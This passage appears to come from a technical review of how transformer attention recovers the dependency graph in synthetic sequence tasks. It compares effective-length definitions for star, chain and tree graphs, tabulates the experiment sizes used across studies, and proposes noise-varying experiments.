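The bound on roots holds only for the number of training steps in the theorem. With further training on the same estimates, gradient ascent would eventually concentrate a root's attention on whichever token has the largest estimation error. Training for too long could therefore add false edges, even after all the true edges have been recovered.

### A star-shaped graph

The graph's shape matters as well as its number of tokens. Suppose token 1 is the parent of all the others. In the permutation example, each child shares 9λ² of χ² information with token 1 and 9λ⁴ with each of its siblings, so comparing dependence scores would find the graph easily.

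Nichani and colleagues' theorem does not cover this graph, because almost every token is a leaf and the effective sequence length stays close to 1 no matter how many tokens there are.

The problem goes beyond the proof, as a calculation that is not in their paper shows. The score g divides by a letter's stationary frequency, but the network's actual gradient divides by the letter's frequency in the sequence. In a long star, all the children are draws from the same row of the rule, the one for token 1's letter, so the frequencies in the sequence approach that row. The parent's score becomes

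average of [π(letter at i | letter at 1) / π(letter at i | letter at 1)] − 1 = 0.

Every sibling's score is also zero on average, so the first gradient step contains almost no information about the graph.

The gradient vanishes because the graph helps little with this task. All the parent-child pairs in a sequence start from the same letter. If the final token is that letter, the correct prediction is the overall frequency of letters, which the untrained network already predicts. If it is any other letter, the sequence contains no example of what should follow. Wei and colleagues' task avoids this problem because each prompt contains several independent sequences, and token 1 can differ between them.

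### Effective length also depends on noise

Cheng and colleagues use a finer definition of effective length,

T² / Σ λ^d(i, j),

where the sum covers all pairs of tokens, d(i, j) is the number of edges between them, and λ measures how much dependence survives each edge. In the permutation example this is the same λ as before. The next table applies both definitions to graphs of 1,000 tokens.

| Graph | Nichani and colleagues' definition | Cheng and colleagues', λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
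|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs of inputs and labels | 1,000 | 909 | 667 | 526 |
| Chain | 1,000 | 818 | 334 | 53 |
| Star | 1 | 90 | 4 | 1.2 |

In a long star, the effective length under the finer definition approaches 1/λ², so extra tokens eventually stop helping. In a chain, the effective length keeps growing with the number of tokens, but more slowly when there is little noise. Less noise makes each parent more informative, which strengthens the signal, but it also makes the tokens more alike, which reduces the number of independent observations.

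Effective length also enters a bound in Wei and colleagues' paper. They state that, for the token at position h, the initial gradient on the parent exceeds the gradient on any other candidate by at least

[γ³/(2S) − 2C/√T_eff] / (h − 1),

where C is a constant. The margin for a token at position 50 is about a twelfth of the margin at position 5. With ten letters and γ = 0.5, the bound is positive only if the effective length exceeds about 100,000 times C².

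The trees that Wei and colleagues use fall far short of the bound. Each token picks its parent uniformly from the earlier positions, so half the tokens are leaves on average, and the effective length as Nichani and colleagues define it stays near 2 at any graph size. The gradients that Wei and colleagues plot still match the tree, which suggests that the bound is much too strict for typical graphs.

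### The sizes that researchers have tried

The following table lists the largest setting in each study. These maxima do not always come from the same run.

| Study | Largest graph | Letters | Parents per token | Attention layers | Data | Evidence of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | 20 tokens | 10 | 3 | 2 | 131,072 batches of 1,024 sequences | Average attention on the parent |
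| Cheng and colleagues | 10 tokens (100 for training speed) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10,000 samples per dataset | F1 score and structural Hamming distance |
| Wei and colleagues | 50 tokens | 50 | 1 | 2 | 1,024 new prompts per step | Average log attention on the parent |
| D'Angelo and colleagues | 128 tokens | 5 | 1 | 3 | 256 new sequences per step | Prediction error and attention maps |
| Edelman and colleagues | 100 tokens | 3 | 2 | 2 | New sequences throughout | Loss and attention maps |
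| Bietti and colleagues | 256 characters | 65 | 1 | 2 | Sequences based on Shakespeare | Attention to the preceding token |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Order-8 chain | 2 | 8 | 3 | Three runs per order | Gap to the best possible loss |
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | 16 leaves | 4 | Unobserved | 4 | 262,144 sequences | Attention maps |
| *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* | 50 variables | Numerical data | 3 on average | 4 | Simulated time series | Accuracy of the extracted edges |

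Sequence length is a poor guide to how much structure a network has recovered, because the longest sequences have the simplest graphs. In D'Angelo and colleagues' task, one lag determines every parent in a sequence of 128 tokens, and identifying it among five possible lags takes 2.3 bits of information. In Wei and colleagues' task, the graph is one of 362,880 trees over ten tokens, and identifying it takes 18.5 bits.

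Wei and colleagues used their 50-token run to test whether the weights matched the transition rule. They measured attention on the true parents only in sequences of at most 20 tokens. The evidence that attention marks the right parents in irregular graphs over letters therefore covers sequences of up to about 20 tokens.

### Experiments on size and sample size

*Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* tests a transformer that imitates a solver and does not store the graph in its attention. The test varies the graph and the sample size, using seven benchmark networks and ten draws of noise for each sample size, for a total of 220 datasets. The transformer's replay of the solver's updates produced the same graph as the solver on every dataset.

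The solver's mean structural Hamming distance was about 6.3 on CHILD, a network with 20 variables and 25 edges, and 32 on ALARM, which has 37 variables and 46 edges. NOTEARS, the method based on linear equations, scored 5 and 21. Divided by the number of true edges, the solver's error rose from about 0.25 to 0.70. Since the transformer reproduced the solver exactly, this increase reflects the solver's limits and offers little guidance on how attention patterns change with graph size.

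The closest result for attention comes from Wei and colleagues, who plot the loss on the true parent against the number of examples in the prompt, but only for 15-token sequences and a fixed first layer.

No published study appears to plot the share of correctly recovered edges against the noise level, the number of training sequences, or the size of an irregular graph. None appears to report how often roots receive false parents as the graph grows, either. The lack of results on the number of training sequences is the most surprising, because Nichani and colleagues' finite-sample argument requires on the order of T_eff log T sequences, about 60 for a chain of 20 tokens before constants, while their training used up to 134 million.

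The permutation rules would make a convenient test, because λ changes the noise without changing the alphabet or the graph. Researchers could train the same network on a chain and on a branching tree at several values of λ and count the edges that a fixed readout recovers. If the gradient scores determine recovery, accuracy should peak near λ = 0.71 on the branching tree, while on the chain it should keep improving as noise falls, at least until the letter frequencies in each sequence become too uneven for the scores to describe the gradient.
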